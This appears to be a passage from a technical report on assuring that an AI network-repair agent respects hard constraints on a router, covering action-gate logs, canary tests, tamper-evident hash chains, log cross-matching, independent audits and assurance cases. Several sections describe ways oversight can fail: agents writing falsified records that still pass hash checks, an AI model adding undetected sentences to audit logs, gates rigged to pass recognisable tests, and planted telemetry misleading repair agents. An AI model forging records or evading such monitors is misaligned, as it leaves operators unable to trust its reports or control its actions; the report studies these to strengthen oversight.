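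The gate should also evaluate every rule, even after one fails. If it stopped at the first failure, it might refuse to toggle mgmt0 because of the hourly rate limit, and the log would not show that the model had proposed something forbidden. The next step belongs in a separate, linked entry because it happens later and nobody should edit an entry once the agent has written it.

The agent should record each proposal before the gate examines it. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, uses this order in an IETF draft about AI systems that refuse to generate harmful content. Every recorded attempt must have exactly one outcome. For R1, this means

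proposals = allowed + refused + errors

If the gate crashes halfway through a check, the log then contains a proposal without an outcome, and the two sides no longer match.

Existing software can produce much of this. Open Policy Agent is a widely used program that evaluates rules for other software. Its *Decision Logs* describes entries with a decision number, the revision of the rules, the input, the result and the answers to certain outside lookups, which engineers can use to replay a decision. However, the program discards entries above a per-second limit if operators set one, and it drops the lookup answers if they make an entry too large. It also uploads entries in batches after making the decisions, which C4 does not permit on R1, where the gate has to wait until each record is safely stored. That wait hardly matters at about 20 model queries an hour.

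No standard format for these records exists yet. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that an IETF working group's draft on agent identity requires logs to include the requested action but not its arguments. On R1, such a log could record a refused cost change without the proposed cost. Other IETF drafts define whole records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies general fields such as the agent's identity and each action's outcome, and Dembowski (2026) adds a receipt for denied actions with a hash of the rules in force.

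Missing fields also cause false alarms. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a monitor checked old agent logs against general rules and flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps.

### What the number of rejections can show

Suppose R1's gate refuses 60 of 600 proposals in one month, after refusing 6 of 600 the month before. None of the 60 is a violation, but engineers should find out why the number rose:

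| Possible cause | Evidence in the records |
|---|---|
| The model is badly informed | The prompts contain an old list of protected targets |
| Someone is attacking the agent | The proposals follow strange text in a log message, or readings that a second source contradicts |
| A rule is too strict | Most rejections concern one target, and engineers would have made the same repair |
| Data is missing | The gate refused because it could not complete a check |
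| The agent is retrying | Several rejections belong to the same fault |

A planted reading can be as dangerous as a planted instruction. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which crafted requests created misleading telemetry, and repair agents that relied on it compromised their own systems. Retries are far less dangerous, but they inflate the rejection count. With three retries allowed, one fault can produce four rejections, so 60 rejections could come from only 15 faults. Engineers should count both faults and rejections.

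A month with no rejections is also ambiguous. The model may have proposed only permitted actions, partly because the agent lists the constraints in every prompt. The gate could also be off, or the agent could have stopped recording refusals. Because the prompt affects what the model proposes, a fall in rejections after someone improves the prompt is no evidence about the gate.

Some software never records the tool calls it refuses. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-agent, a program that lets language models edit code. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the program refuses the reply, asks for another and saves neither the reply nor its own refusal. With one of the models, 19 of the 28 saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made, yet all 19 looked complete.

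### Forbidden proposals on a schedule

An operator can check whether the gate is on by sending it a forbidden proposal. Most forbidden proposals must not be tested with a live executor, but one that would do no harm if it ran can be. On R1, for example, engineers can propose clearing the counters on mgmt0. The gate must refuse because mgmt0 is a protected target. If the gate is off, R1 only resets some statistics, and the engineers can still log in.

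The test proposal should enter the agent where the AI model's answers do, so that it passes through the same software. It should arrive at random times and carry no mark identifying it as a test, because software that is faulty or designed to deceive could otherwise reject the tests and allow everything else. The test program keeps its own list of what it sent, so engineers can subtract these rejections from the monthly count. They should also confirm that the protected-target rule rejected the proposal, and not just the rate limit. If R1 clears the counters, the test program should disable the agent's account at once.

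If the gate is tested once an hour, a failure can go unnoticed for up to an hour. The rate limits are part of the gate, so the agent might make far more than five changes in that time.

This method covers only rules that can be broken harmlessly. For example, when exactly 40 ports are up, no proposal to shut a ninth port is harmless. Engineers can instead send such proposals to a copy of the gate that has no executor, and compare hashes to confirm that the copy and the live gate run the same program and rules.

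*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a way to show results like these to outsiders. A test program attacks a new copy of the system, then signs a document that contains each attack, the reason the system refused it and the complete log of the attempt. Anyone with the operator's public key can check that the log contains none of the events that a successful attack would have produced. If an attack succeeds, the document lists it as an "unexpected pass" and remains valid, so an honest operator can publish failures too.

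To keep an operator from presenting an old result as new, Sabey's format gives each run a fresh number, called a seed, which determines some of the names and the order of some steps. The reader recomputes these from the seed, and a log from an earlier run won't match. Sabey acknowledges that the operator still runs and signs its own tests, and that nothing in the document ties the tested copy to the software in service. Harmless tests of the live gate address the second weakness but not the first.

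### Estimating what two checks both miss

A gate can be on and still allow some forbidden proposals. Engineers can look for these by replaying recorded proposals with the data the rules read at the time. Suppose they run 10,000 old proposals through both the gate and a separately written program that examines the configuration change each proposal would cause. The gate flags 190 proposals and the program flags 180, including 171 that both flag.

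Biologists use such overlaps to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them and see what share of the next catch has marks. Here, the gate flagged 171 of the 180 proposals that the other program flagged, or 95%. If the gate catches 95% of all forbidden proposals, its 190 flags imply a total of 190 / 0.95 = 200. In general,

estimated total = (flagged by A × flagged by B) / flagged by both

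The two checks flagged 190 + 180 − 171 = 199 different proposals, so the estimate is that one forbidden proposal got past both. The true number could easily be zero or two by chance.

An engineer should review all 28 proposals on which the checks disagree, starting with the nine that only the second program flagged, because the gate would have allowed them. Some of the 28 may be false alarms, which would inflate the estimate.

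The estimate has a larger error if the two checks tend to miss the same things. Suppose another 50 of the 10,000 proposals were forbidden because they targeted a port that carries management traffic. Both checks read an inventory that lists it as an ordinary port, so neither flags any of the 50. The counts of 190, 180 and 171 stay the same, and the estimate is still one miss when the real number is about 51.

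The estimate can be too low even if the checks share no data. Suppose there are 100 obvious forbidden proposals and 200 subtle ones. Each check catches all the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, independently of the other check. Each then flags 200 proposals, and 150 are flagged by both. The formula gives a total of 267, of which 17 escaped both checks, but the true total is 300, of which 50 escaped. So a low estimate is only weak evidence that the gate is sound, though a high one is still a reason to distrust it.

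### Making changes to the log visible

Someone who breaks into the agent's server, or an operator with something to hide, may alter the records. A hash chain makes this visible. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, recordₙ)

where H is the hash function and n is the entry's number. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 501. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an access-control system that keeps every decision in such a chain, and its checking program reports the first break and whether an entry is missing or altered.

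An intruder who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing the chain. In a log of 10,000 entries, changing entry 500 means recalculating 9,501 hashes, which takes a fraction of a second. The remedy is to store the latest hash regularly with someone else. If R1's agent does this every hour, an intruder can rewrite only the entries added since the last deposit without being detected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that a log that only the operator controls still requires trust in the operator, so the hash should go to a party outside the company.

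A Merkle tree lets an outsider check one log entry without seeing the rest, which helps when the other entries contain secrets. A program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, which the outsider can use to recompute the root. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

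None of these techniques shows that the agent recorded an event, or recorded it truthfully. Dai and colleagues modified a coding program so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had not written. The program's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Zhao proves the general point by comparing a history in which the agent takes only permitted actions with one in which it also takes a forbidden action and does not record it. The agent's log, signatures, hash chain and any hashes stored elsewhere are the same in both cases, so no method that relies only on these can distinguish the two histories. Kamimura's rule of one outcome per attempt has the same limit, because the totals also match when the agent records neither the attempt nor its outcome.

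Careful readers often miss altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and mixed the altered versions with the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records, and groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, identified 37%.

### Matching the agent's log with the router's

The missing evidence has to come from a record that the agent does not write. R1 keeps its own log of configuration changes, known as commits, with the time and the account that made each one. Three of the agent's five actions change no configuration: clearing counters, refreshing routes and clearing a session. Engineers therefore also need R1's log of commands. They then compare these logs with the agent's in both directions:

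| R1's logs | Agent's log | What engineers should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A change | Approval of the same change | The records agree |
| A change | Nothing | The change bypassed the gate, the agent lost the record, or someone else used its account |
| A change | A rejection | The executor ran something the gate refused; stop the agent |
| A change to a different value | Approval | The gate and the executor interpreted the proposal differently |
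| Nothing | Approval | The command failed or got lost, or the approval record is false |

If R1 reverts an unconfirmed change by itself, the revert should match the planned undo in the agent's log.

Dai and colleagues compared records in this way, using a separate ledger of everything that passed between each program and its AI model and of every process the program started. With rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They then asked an AI model that knew the rules to add sentences to the records without detection. All 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because several sentences could match the same ledger entry. Letting each entry match only once closed this gap. On R1, each approval should likewise cover only one change, or the agent could repeat an approved toggle without a second approval.

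Matching would be easier if both logs used the same identifier. *External Trace ID for Configuration Tracing* (Quilbeuf, Claise and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that links a change on a device to the system that requested it. The draft expired in May 2026, during its working group's final review. Without such an identifier, engineers have to match changes by account, time, target and value. This is manageable at five repairs an hour if the two logs' clocks agree.

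R1's logs cannot confirm rejections, because refused proposals never reach the router. The AI service could provide the second record of these proposals if it stores its answers. Every answer that contains a proposal should have a matching entry in the agent's log. Dai and colleagues obtained one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all were identical to the copies in their own ledger.

Showing that nothing went wrong requires complete logs from R1 for the whole period, although one unapproved change is enough to show that something did. If an hour of R1's logs is missing, Zhao's method treats the claim for that hour as undecidable. The comparison also misses any change that R1 does not log, so engineers should check that R1 logs changes made by every method.

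### Secrets, retention and storage

The agent's records can contain secrets. A snapshot of a BGP peer's configuration may include the password for the session, and prompts describe parts of the network. Smith and Pai want the agent to remove credentials when it logs its own settings at startup, and the same approach makes sense for snapshots. Open Policy Agent can erase chosen fields before it uploads an entry, and it lists the erased fields so readers know what is missing. The gate's rules must not depend on an erased field, or engineers could not replay the decision.

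Kamimura goes further and forbids storing the prompt, allowing only its hash. Engineers would then be unable to find out why R1's model made a bad proposal. Smith and Pai instead require the full text. Encrypting the text and restricting access to it is a reasonable compromise. A plain hash also protects a short secret poorly, because an attacker can hash likely passwords until one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which an attacker cannot compute without the secret key.

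Copying the log elsewhere can itself violate C3. Smith and Pai suggest forwarding records to an external log server, but that server is not among the destinations they exempt from C3. R1's operator should put the log server on the list of approved destinations and send other outside parties only hashes.

Smith and Pai recommend keeping fault and repair records for at least 365 days. The operator should keep all the gate's decisions, including approvals, for the same period. If engineers discover a bug in the gate after ten months, they need to replay everything it allowed in that time. Deleting old entries would normally break the hash chain, but *aiAuthZ* avoids this by hashing a fingerprint of the sensitive text instead of the text itself, so the system can erase the text and still verify the chain.

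Rejection records take up little space. Shah and Kathrotia's rejection records averaged 524 bytes, and their action records averaged 711. At the default limit of 20 model queries an hour, R1's agent makes 175,200 queries a year. If each query produces two 711-byte records and 20 kilobytes of prompt and answer, a year's records take up less than 4 gigabytes.

Detection records need much more storage than the gate's records. Smith and Pai require the agent to log every decision about whether a reading is abnormal, including decisions not to raise an alarm. If R1's agent checks 500 readings every 30 seconds, it makes about 526 million such decisions a year. At 524 bytes each, their records fill about 275 gigabytes before compression. An operator who needs to save space should reduce these records first and leave the gate's records intact.

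### Logging duties in law

Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed this requirement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the start date is 2 August 2028. A grace period covers certain systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

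The duty might not apply to R1's agent. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure. An agent that repairs routers for a national telephone network might qualify, while one in an office network probably would not. The operator needs a legal opinion on its particular deployment.

Even where Article 12 applies, it does not specify which records would settle a claim such as "the agent never shut mgmt0". *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article does not require cryptographic tamper evidence either. Technical standards may supply some of the detail. Zhao reports that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026 and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The Act requires companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months, about half the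 period Smith and Pai recommend.

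## Independent audit

If the company that builds R1's agent also writes its rules, proves its gate correct, runs the tests and collects the records, then the company's misreadings and its interest in a good result affect all the evidence. An independent auditor works out separately what the agent must never do, looks for signs that it has done it or could do it, and reports the findings. How much an audit adds depends on who the auditor is and what they are allowed to see.

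### Who checks, and what they can see

| Checker | What it can see | What can bend its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's developers | Source code, design notes and every failed test | They repeat their own misreadings, and a failure delays their release |
| Another team at the builder | The same, if managers allow it | Both teams answer to the same managers and may share assumptions |
| The network operator | Live logs, cabling and its engineers' complaints, but often not the source code | It has paid for the agent and is counting on the savings |
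| A paid outside firm | Whatever the contract allows | The client chose the firm and may or may not hire it again |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | It has few specialists, so it may lean on the company's explanations |

More independent auditors usually have less access. The builder's developers may remember a script added during an outage, while a regulator would not know to ask about it. Some AI developers are trying to narrow this gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, with independence meaning that they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

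Independent funding is harder to arrange. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

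R1's operator can at least reduce the pressure on a paid firm. It can fix the fee in advance and appoint the firm for several years, so that the firm does not lose its next contract over one bad report. It can also refuse to buy other services from the firm, and agree at the start that the firm may publish its findings.

An outside auditor still needs evidence that doesn't come from the builder. If the auditor reruns the builder's tests with the builder's checker, it can show that the builder reported its results honestly, but it will not discover that the builder misunderstood C1, because the tests and the checker contain the same misunderstanding.

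### Fixing the version under review

The auditor first records hashes of everything that affects the gate's decisions: the gate's program, the rule set, the action registry, the protected list, the network model, R1's own access rules and the router software. The auditor then hashes the same items on the live server and on R1. Any mismatch means the version under review is not the one in service.

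When Anthropic revised a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions separately and listed the differences between its two reviews. METR also promised to update its review if the public version changed in any way that affected its opinions.

The audit report should list the changes that end its validity, because R1's configuration can change every day and a report that expired with every change would soon be useless. Adding a port to the protected list only makes the gate stricter, so the findings on C1 to C4 still hold. Those findings are no longer valid after someone removes a port, edits a rule or installs a new version of the gate.

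The NGMN Alliance warns that an agent that passed certification may fail it after learning and adapting. On R1, the gate does not learn, so this affects only findings about what the AI model tends to propose.

### Writing the constraints again

Next, the auditor reads the written policy, talks to the engineers who log in to R1, and writes a set of rules without looking at the builder's. Reading the builder's rules first would make it hard to notice what they leave out.

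Suppose R1 checks engineers' passwords with a central login server, which it reaches through a traffic port. The finished rule for C1 protects the path between the engineers' network and R1's management addresses, but not the path from R1 to the login server. An OSPF cost change could therefore leave mgmt0 reachable while R1 rejected every login, unless R1 had local accounts to fall back on. The builder's tests might miss this if the emulated network used local accounts. An auditor who started from the words "never impairs management access" and asked an engineer to demonstrate a login would have a good chance of spotting it.

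The auditor can then give both sets of rules to a solver and ask for an action *a* and a state *s* such that

the gate allows *a* in *s*, and the auditor's rules forbid *a* in *s*

Each answer the solver returns comes from either a flaw in the gate or a mistake by the auditor, and the two sides have to settle which. For the login server, the solver would return a cost change that changes the server's path but not the engineers' path. Disagreements where the gate is stricter than the auditor matter less. If the auditor reads C2 as requiring one working traffic port and the gate requires 40, the gate may block some useful repairs, but C2 still holds.

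### Bypasses, reruns and unseen tests

The auditor should repeat the search for ways around the gate before looking at the builder's list, then compare the two. Old trouble tickets are a good place to look for routes missing from both lists, because engineers under pressure create shortcuts and forget to remove them.

The auditor should also build the gate from its source code and compare the result with the program in service. Otherwise the proofs could be about code that nobody runs. (This works only if the builder's tools produce an identical program every time, which developers have to arrange in advance.) Most of the builder's evidence is then quick to reproduce:

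| Evidence | Machine time |
|---|---|
| All 3,276,924 proposals in one network state | 55 minutes |
| 131 million sampled tests of the gate's simple rules | 36 hours |
| 480 fault-injection runs | 40 hours |

That is 77 hours, plus the solver's time for the proofs. The auditor cannot repeat 131 million tests of the whole agent, which would take 2.5 years on 100 emulated networks. If the builder claims to have run them, the auditor can rerun a few hundred at random and check whether the results match.

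An auditor learns more from new tests than from repeating the builder's. Developers fix whatever their own tests expose, so a gate that passes all of them may do well only on those tests. Suppose the gate passes all 480 of the builder's runs but allows three of the auditor's 60 new forbidden proposals. The three failures matter more than the 480 passes because they show that the builder's tests missed something the gate gets wrong. The auditor should keep the new tests secret until the audit is over and use fresh ones for the next audit, since the builder will by then have fixed those three cases and perhaps nothing else.

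The auditor can also check the builder's tests by planting errors in a copy of the gate. If the tests miss four out of ten of these errors, the builder's passing results deserve much less weight.

### How many changes to examine

The auditor also needs to know what the agent has done in service. Suppose the agent's account sent R1 10,000 commands last year. A program can match all of them to the gate's approvals, so this step needs no sampling. But the program will accept a false approval that somebody added afterwards. A person has to check whether each approval is genuine, whether the gate had true data when it decided, and whether R1 did what the record describes. If this takes 20 minutes per command, checking all 10,000 would take one person nearly two years.

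The auditor therefore examines a random sample. Suppose a share q of the commands had no genuine approval. The chance that a sample of n commands contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 1%, this first reaches 95% at n = 299, by the same arithmetic as for violation-free tests. Examining 299 commands takes about 100 hours, which is reasonable for an annual audit.

A clean sample does not show that every command had approval. It only makes it unlikely that as many as 1% lacked it, and 1% of 10,000 is 100 commands. The sample is much weaker against rarer problems:

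| Unapproved commands among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 299 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

The last row is the relevant one for C1, because a single command can lock the engineers out. Random sampling is good at finding sloppy record-keeping but poor at finding a single disastrous event.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every unapproved command in the sample. If a careful forgery fools the auditor one time in five, a sample of 299 has only a 91% chance of exposing the problem, and the auditor needs 373 commands to raise the chance back to 95%.

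The auditor must draw the sample from R1's own logs, because a sample from the agent's records could never include a command that the agent failed to record. The operator should hand over complete logs before the auditor picks the random numbers, so that nobody can alter the selected entries first.

In addition to the random sample, the auditor should examine every command of the most dangerous kinds. On R1, these are OSPF cost changes, snapshot restores, and any command sent within a few minutes of a restart or a gap in the logs. R1 may receive only a couple of hundred of these a year. They do not count towards the 299, because the auditor did not choose them at random.

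Approval doesn't establish that a command complied with the hard constraints. An engineer and a faulty gate could both have approved raising the cost of eth12 to 40, and the change could still have cut off logins at lo0. Resetting the counters on an unused port without approval harms nobody, although it is a serious failure of the gate. The auditor therefore has to compare the sampled commands with both the approvals and independent records of successful and failed logins.

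### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

An auditor may think a claim is probably true and still find the case for it weak. In May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

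An auditor of R1 could end up in the same position. They might find that nobody had tested the network model against past changes, but still believe that the agent never violated C1 last year, mostly because it made only 20 cost changes. That belief would be reasonable, but it would give the operator no reason to let the agent make 2,000 cost changes next year.

The audit report should give the auditor's opinion of the claim and of the evidence separately. It should also state which versions the auditor examined, what access the operator refused, which planned tests did not take place, which failures the builder has since fixed, and who paid for the audit. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) opens with some of these details. It states that the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal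 report, that their review was relatively lightweight, and that they lacked the employee-like access that Anthropic has since offered. It also discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

Parts of an auditor's report will be too sensitive to publish, since a full account of R1's management paths would help an attacker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) has a workable arrangement in which Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

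### What industry schemes examine

No current telecoms industry scheme would establish that R1's agent obeys C1 to C4, though some would give an auditor useful material.

The closest example is a TM Forum project called Zero-trust agents for Autonomous Networks. TM Forum says that only approved agents may operate, a policy check precedes every action, and the system stores evidence for critical actions. The team demonstrated it at TM Forum's DTW Ignite event in 2026 and won an award. The project concerns individual actions, so it is directly relevant to the claim. But the demonstration is evidence from the team that built the system, and TM Forum mentions no outside audit. The project also aims to get agents into governed production within hours, which is less time than rerunning R1's tests would take.

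TM Forum is also working with Accenture on a certificate. TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* (2026) calls the underlying scheme a benchmark for autonomous network agents. But according to Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*, the benchmark covers governance and trust procedures and will lead to a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification. That describes an examination of the organisation's processes, and a company with excellent processes could still have a gate whose protected list omits lo0.

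The certificate's independence also needs a closer look, because Accenture helps businesses deploy AI and its head of responsible AI has joined TM Forum's AI and Data Mission Board. An operator that relies on the certificate should find out who assesses Accenture's clients.

A separate TM Forum scheme validates operators' autonomy levels, which measure how much they have automated. Only evaluators who have completed the scheme's training may carry out the assessments. Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress* reported that 13 member companies had put staff through the training. One of them is IBM, which also sells network automation consulting. A higher level means that the agent has more authority, so the claim that it never violates its constraints matters more, but is no more likely to be true.

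TM Forum's advice is closer to what R1 needs. Daws (2026) reports in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* that the association wants operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions.

The NGMN Alliance offers guidance but no certification. It recommends that operators test each agent in a sandbox before deployment and audit its actions afterwards. It reports that the industry is still debating certification, including what some call driver's licences for AI agents, and that detailed frameworks for certifying and testing agents are missing. The alliance's project leads said in Fierce Network's *NGMN* interview that a stable identity for each agent would help with audits and incident investigations. They added that the alliance cannot see how far operators have put this into practice.

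The GSMA, a trade association for mobile operators, runs a test bed where members can compare the performance, cost and accuracy of ten language models and four agents, one of which diagnoses network faults and suggests repairs. The test bed evaluates the usefulness of the agents themselves rather than the company that runs them, but the GSMA's announcement describes no test of whether an agent attempts a forbidden action or whether a gate stops it.

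Companies can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The assessors check whether the company has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. They may read a sample of test reports, but they are not required to rerun the tests or derive C1 again. The certificate normally lasts three years, with annual visits, and R1's rules could change many times between visits. The certificate is useful evidence that someone at the company is responsible for fixing a faulty gate, but it doesn't show that the gate works.

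### When the law requires an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act would probably not require an outside audit of R1's agent, even if it classified the agent as high-risk.

The classification is uncertain because, like the Act's logging duty, it depends on whether the agent is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. Even on a public telecoms network, it is unclear whether an agent meets that definition. Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health, safety and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. It excludes components whose only purpose is cybersecurity.

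An agent that restores lost routes can be read as falling outside the definition of a safety component, because it protects a service. The opposite argument is that the Act's 2024 definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. If R1 carries emergency calls, an agent that shuts its ports could endanger people. The operator of such a network has to settle the question by 2 December 2027, when the duties for this category begin.

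If the agent is high-risk, its provider must use a procedure called internal control under Article 43 of the Act. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and declares that the system complies. No outside assessor takes part. Among the uses in this list, only certain biometric systems may need one, although the European Commission can extend the requirement. After a substantial modification, the provider must carry out a new assessment, again by itself. National authorities can demand the documentation and, under stricter conditions, the source code, but they might never do so.

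Different rules apply to AI inside a product. If EU product-safety law already requires an outside assessor for the product, the assessment also covers an AI safety component within it. These duties start on 2 August 2028. R1's agent runs on a separate server, so these rules are unlikely to apply to it.

National authorities could instead order an outside audit under the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which covers important telecoms operators. The authority can carry out the security audit itself or have an independent body do it, and the operator normally pays for a targeted audit by such a body. A NIS2 audit could examine the agent's accounts and the routes around its gate, but the directive does not require the auditor to check whether the agent can break C1 through a permitted cost change.

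US audit rules for frontier AI developers and the White House accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors, both cover the company that makes the model, not an operator that uses it to repair routers.

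## Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient

Once the proofs, tests, records and audit are available, someone at the company that runs R1 has to decide what the agent may do on its own. An assurance case is a document that connects the evidence to that decision. It states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each one along with the doubts that could defeat it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

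*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the use of safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The practice has since spread to railways, aviation, medicine and defence. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using the notation in SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), but a table works just as well for a small case.

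### An assurance case for C1

The claim needs a definite scope. For R1 it could read: "With the listed versions of the gate, the rules and the router software, no action by the agent will impair management access to R1." It has four parts:

| Part of the claim | Main evidence | Rests mostly on | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is right | Engineers demonstrate a login; an auditor writes the rule again and a solver compares the two versions | Judgement | A login needs something that the rule does not protect |
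| The gate applies the rule | Solver proofs; every possible proposal submitted to the gate | Proof | The proof is about a different version |
| Nothing goes around the gate | A harmless write tried by every other route; R1's own access rules | Tests | There is a route that nobody listed |
| The data is true | The protected list compared with the cabling; port readings compared with a second source; past changes replayed on the network model | Tests | The network model predicts that a path will hold, and it breaks |

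If all four parts are true, C1 must hold. Suppose the agent did impair access. No change bypasses the gate, so the gate allowed this one. The gate applies the rule, so the rule permitted the change based on the gate's data. That data was true, so the rule permitted a change that actually impaired access. But a correct rule never permits such a change, which is a contradiction. The argument works only if the data is still true when the command takes effect, not just when the gate decides.

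Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend that the smaller claims in every step of a case guarantee the larger one, as they do here. Many cases use steps where the smaller claims only make the larger one likely, so doubts about whether it follows can go unnoticed. Because the four parts guarantee C1, anyone who doubts C1 has to doubt at least one of them.

A doubt can concern the claim itself or the evidence for it. A failed login at lo0 after one of the agent's actions contradicts the claim. If the emulated network used local accounts, even a thousand successful logins don't show whether R1 can reach its login server. The second kind of doubt is easier to overlook because every test result looks good.

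According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the author of a case has to defeat each doubt, reduce it, or accept openly that it remains. For C1, the list might look like this:

| Doubt | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted change cuts R1 off from its login server | Add the path to the login server to the rule | Defeated |
| The proof covers an older gate | Compare hashes whenever the agent starts | Defeated |
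| A BGP peer announces the engineers' own addresses, and a route refresh makes R1 accept them | Confirm that R1's filters reject those addresses from every peer | Defeated |
| There is an unlisted route around the gate | Two people search separately; R1's access rules limit what such a route could change | Reduced |
| The network model mispredicts the management path | 400 replayed changes included two dangerous mistakes | Stands |

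The case fails on the last doubt alone, regardless of the others. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that counts resolved doubts. This case would score 3|5, meaning that three of its five doubts are resolved. Adding ten trivial doubts and resolving them would raise the score to 13|15 without making R1 any safer.

The operator can make the evidence sufficient by allowing the agent fewer actions. Suppose all management traffic, including R1's messages to the login server, follows OSPF routes inside the network. Clearing counters, refreshing routes and clearing a BGP session do not change those routes. Neither does toggling a port that leads only to a customer and does not run OSPF. If the agent may do only these things, the argument for C1 no longer depends on the network model. The operator must keep OSPF cost changes and toggles of ports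 between routers off the allow list, even if an engineer would approve them, until the model has a much better record.

### How much a piece of evidence weighs

Evidence can agree with a claim and still give little reason to believe it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure that they describe is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

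where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for evidence that would probably have turned up anyway.

If R1's gate refuses everything C1 forbids, a month without a lockout caused by the agent is certain. If such a month is also 95% likely with a faulty gate, because the AI model rarely proposes anything dangerous, it scores only (1 − 0.95) / (1 + 0.95), or about 0.03, as evidence that the gate works. If a faulty gate would have a 2% chance of refusing all 131,124 proposals that it must refuse in every state, passing that test scores (1 − 0.02) / (1 + 0.02), or 0.96.

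Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to made-up probabilities. Calculating confidence in a whole case is even harder. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method gives trustworthy results, because proponents usually support their method with a single example that produces a plausible answer. R1's operator should therefore not decide whether to switch the agent on by multiplying four percentages and seeing if the product looks high enough.

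### Minimum evidence for C1 to C4

Each row of this table lists the evidence that R1's operator should have, checked by an independent auditor, before relying on the constraint.

| Constraint | Proof | Tests | Evidence in service | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: management access | The gate refuses every action on a protected target, and every action with a changed or missing path prediction | All 3,276,924 proposals; a harmless write by every other route; about 60,000 replays without a dangerous mistake before any action that can move internal paths | Regular login attempts at mgmt0 and lo0 by a program outside the agent | Whether the rule protects everything that a login needs |
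| C2: interfaces | At least 40 other ports stay up, whatever state the ports are in | Port readings against a second source; two shutdowns proposed at once; 48 proposed in turn | Port states from R1's own logs | Whether 40 is enough, and what agents on other routers may do at the same time |
| C3: data leaving R1 | The firewall's rules permit only listed destinations | Attempts to reach unlisted destinations, including by web redirect; fake passwords planted wherever the agent reads | The firewall's log of every connection | What counts as topology, and what approved recipients do with the data |
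| C4: audit trail | No sequence of steps leads to an action without an earlier record | Full disks and crashes at every stage of a repair | An earlier record, in a copy stored elsewhere, for every command in R1's log | Whether the storage really keeps what it confirms |

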